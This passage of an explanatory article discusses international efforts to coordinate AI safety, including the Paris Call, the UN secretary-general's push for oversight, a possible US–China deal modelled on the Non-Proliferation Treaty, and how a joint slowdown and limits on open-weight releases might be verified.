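Other governments have tried to make progress without the two leaders. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to alert one another to serious incidents and allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the document has no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States,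 China, Google and Meta did not sign. The promised alerts could still be useful, since OpenAI took days to connect the July intrusion at Hugging Face to its own test.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on 23 November for the world to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can convene governments but cannot compel them to agree. The Security Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

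Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that the UN should lead, because risks on the scale Amodei describes would not stop at one alliance's borders. It proposes a General Assembly process on verification, with a central role in setting standards for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks. An international body would eventually certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This approach would give a voice to countries that depend on open models, which a deal between two superpowers might ignore. But almost 200 governments are unlikely to agree on such a body before the next few generations of models are released.

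An agreement might come faster if the two leading powers negotiated first, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their diplomats settled most of the text between themselves in 1967, other countries then negotiated changes, and the treaty opened for signature the next year. A similar approach to AI would start with Trump and Xi.

### What would make an agreement bind?

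Both governments would have to prefer a joint slowdown to a race, as companies do in an assurance game. There is little evidence that they do. Each has acknowledged some danger, but Trump has repeatedly refused to slow down, and Chinese officials have treated the request to do so as an attack. A serious accident in a Chinese laboratory might change their minds, as the Hugging Face intrusion helped change Amodei's.

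They would also need to detect cheating before it gave the cheater a useful lead. Suppose both countries agree to run at half speed, and one secretly returns to full speed. It gains half a month of progress on the other every month, so if a three-month lead is worth cheating for, inspectors have six months to find out. If automated research made full speed four times as fast and the agreed speed stayed the same, the cheater would gain 3.5 months every month, and inspectors would have less than four weeks. An agreement is therefore easier to verify before AI research is fully automated.

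There is better evidence that verification could work, at least for large projects. Frontier training needs many thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. Rivals have also accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors each watched the gates of a missile plant in the other's country for 13 years. By contrast, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it.

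Inspecting what chips are doing is harder than counting missiles. Leicht and Singer call verification science "nascent" and say it is not yet clear what is technically possible. IFP recommends using the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures and draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth. This preparation would be worthwhile even for governments that never intended to slow down, because they would learn whether they could trust a later deal.

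Countries outside the deal are a less urgent problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. In that time, the two governments could offer AI access to countries that joined, and threaten those that refused with sanctions or deny them chips. This would work only if members also stopped publishing models that outsiders could build on.

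A binding limit on publication is the condition with the least evidence behind it. Z.ai's brief delay in August showed that a Chinese company may hold back a release for safety reasons, but that was voluntary. The October draft exempts what companies have already published, and Amodei does not want a ban on open weights either. Both sides might accept a shared test for dangerous abilities, with a delay for any open model that failed it, but they would have to agree on the test before somebody published a model that would fail it.
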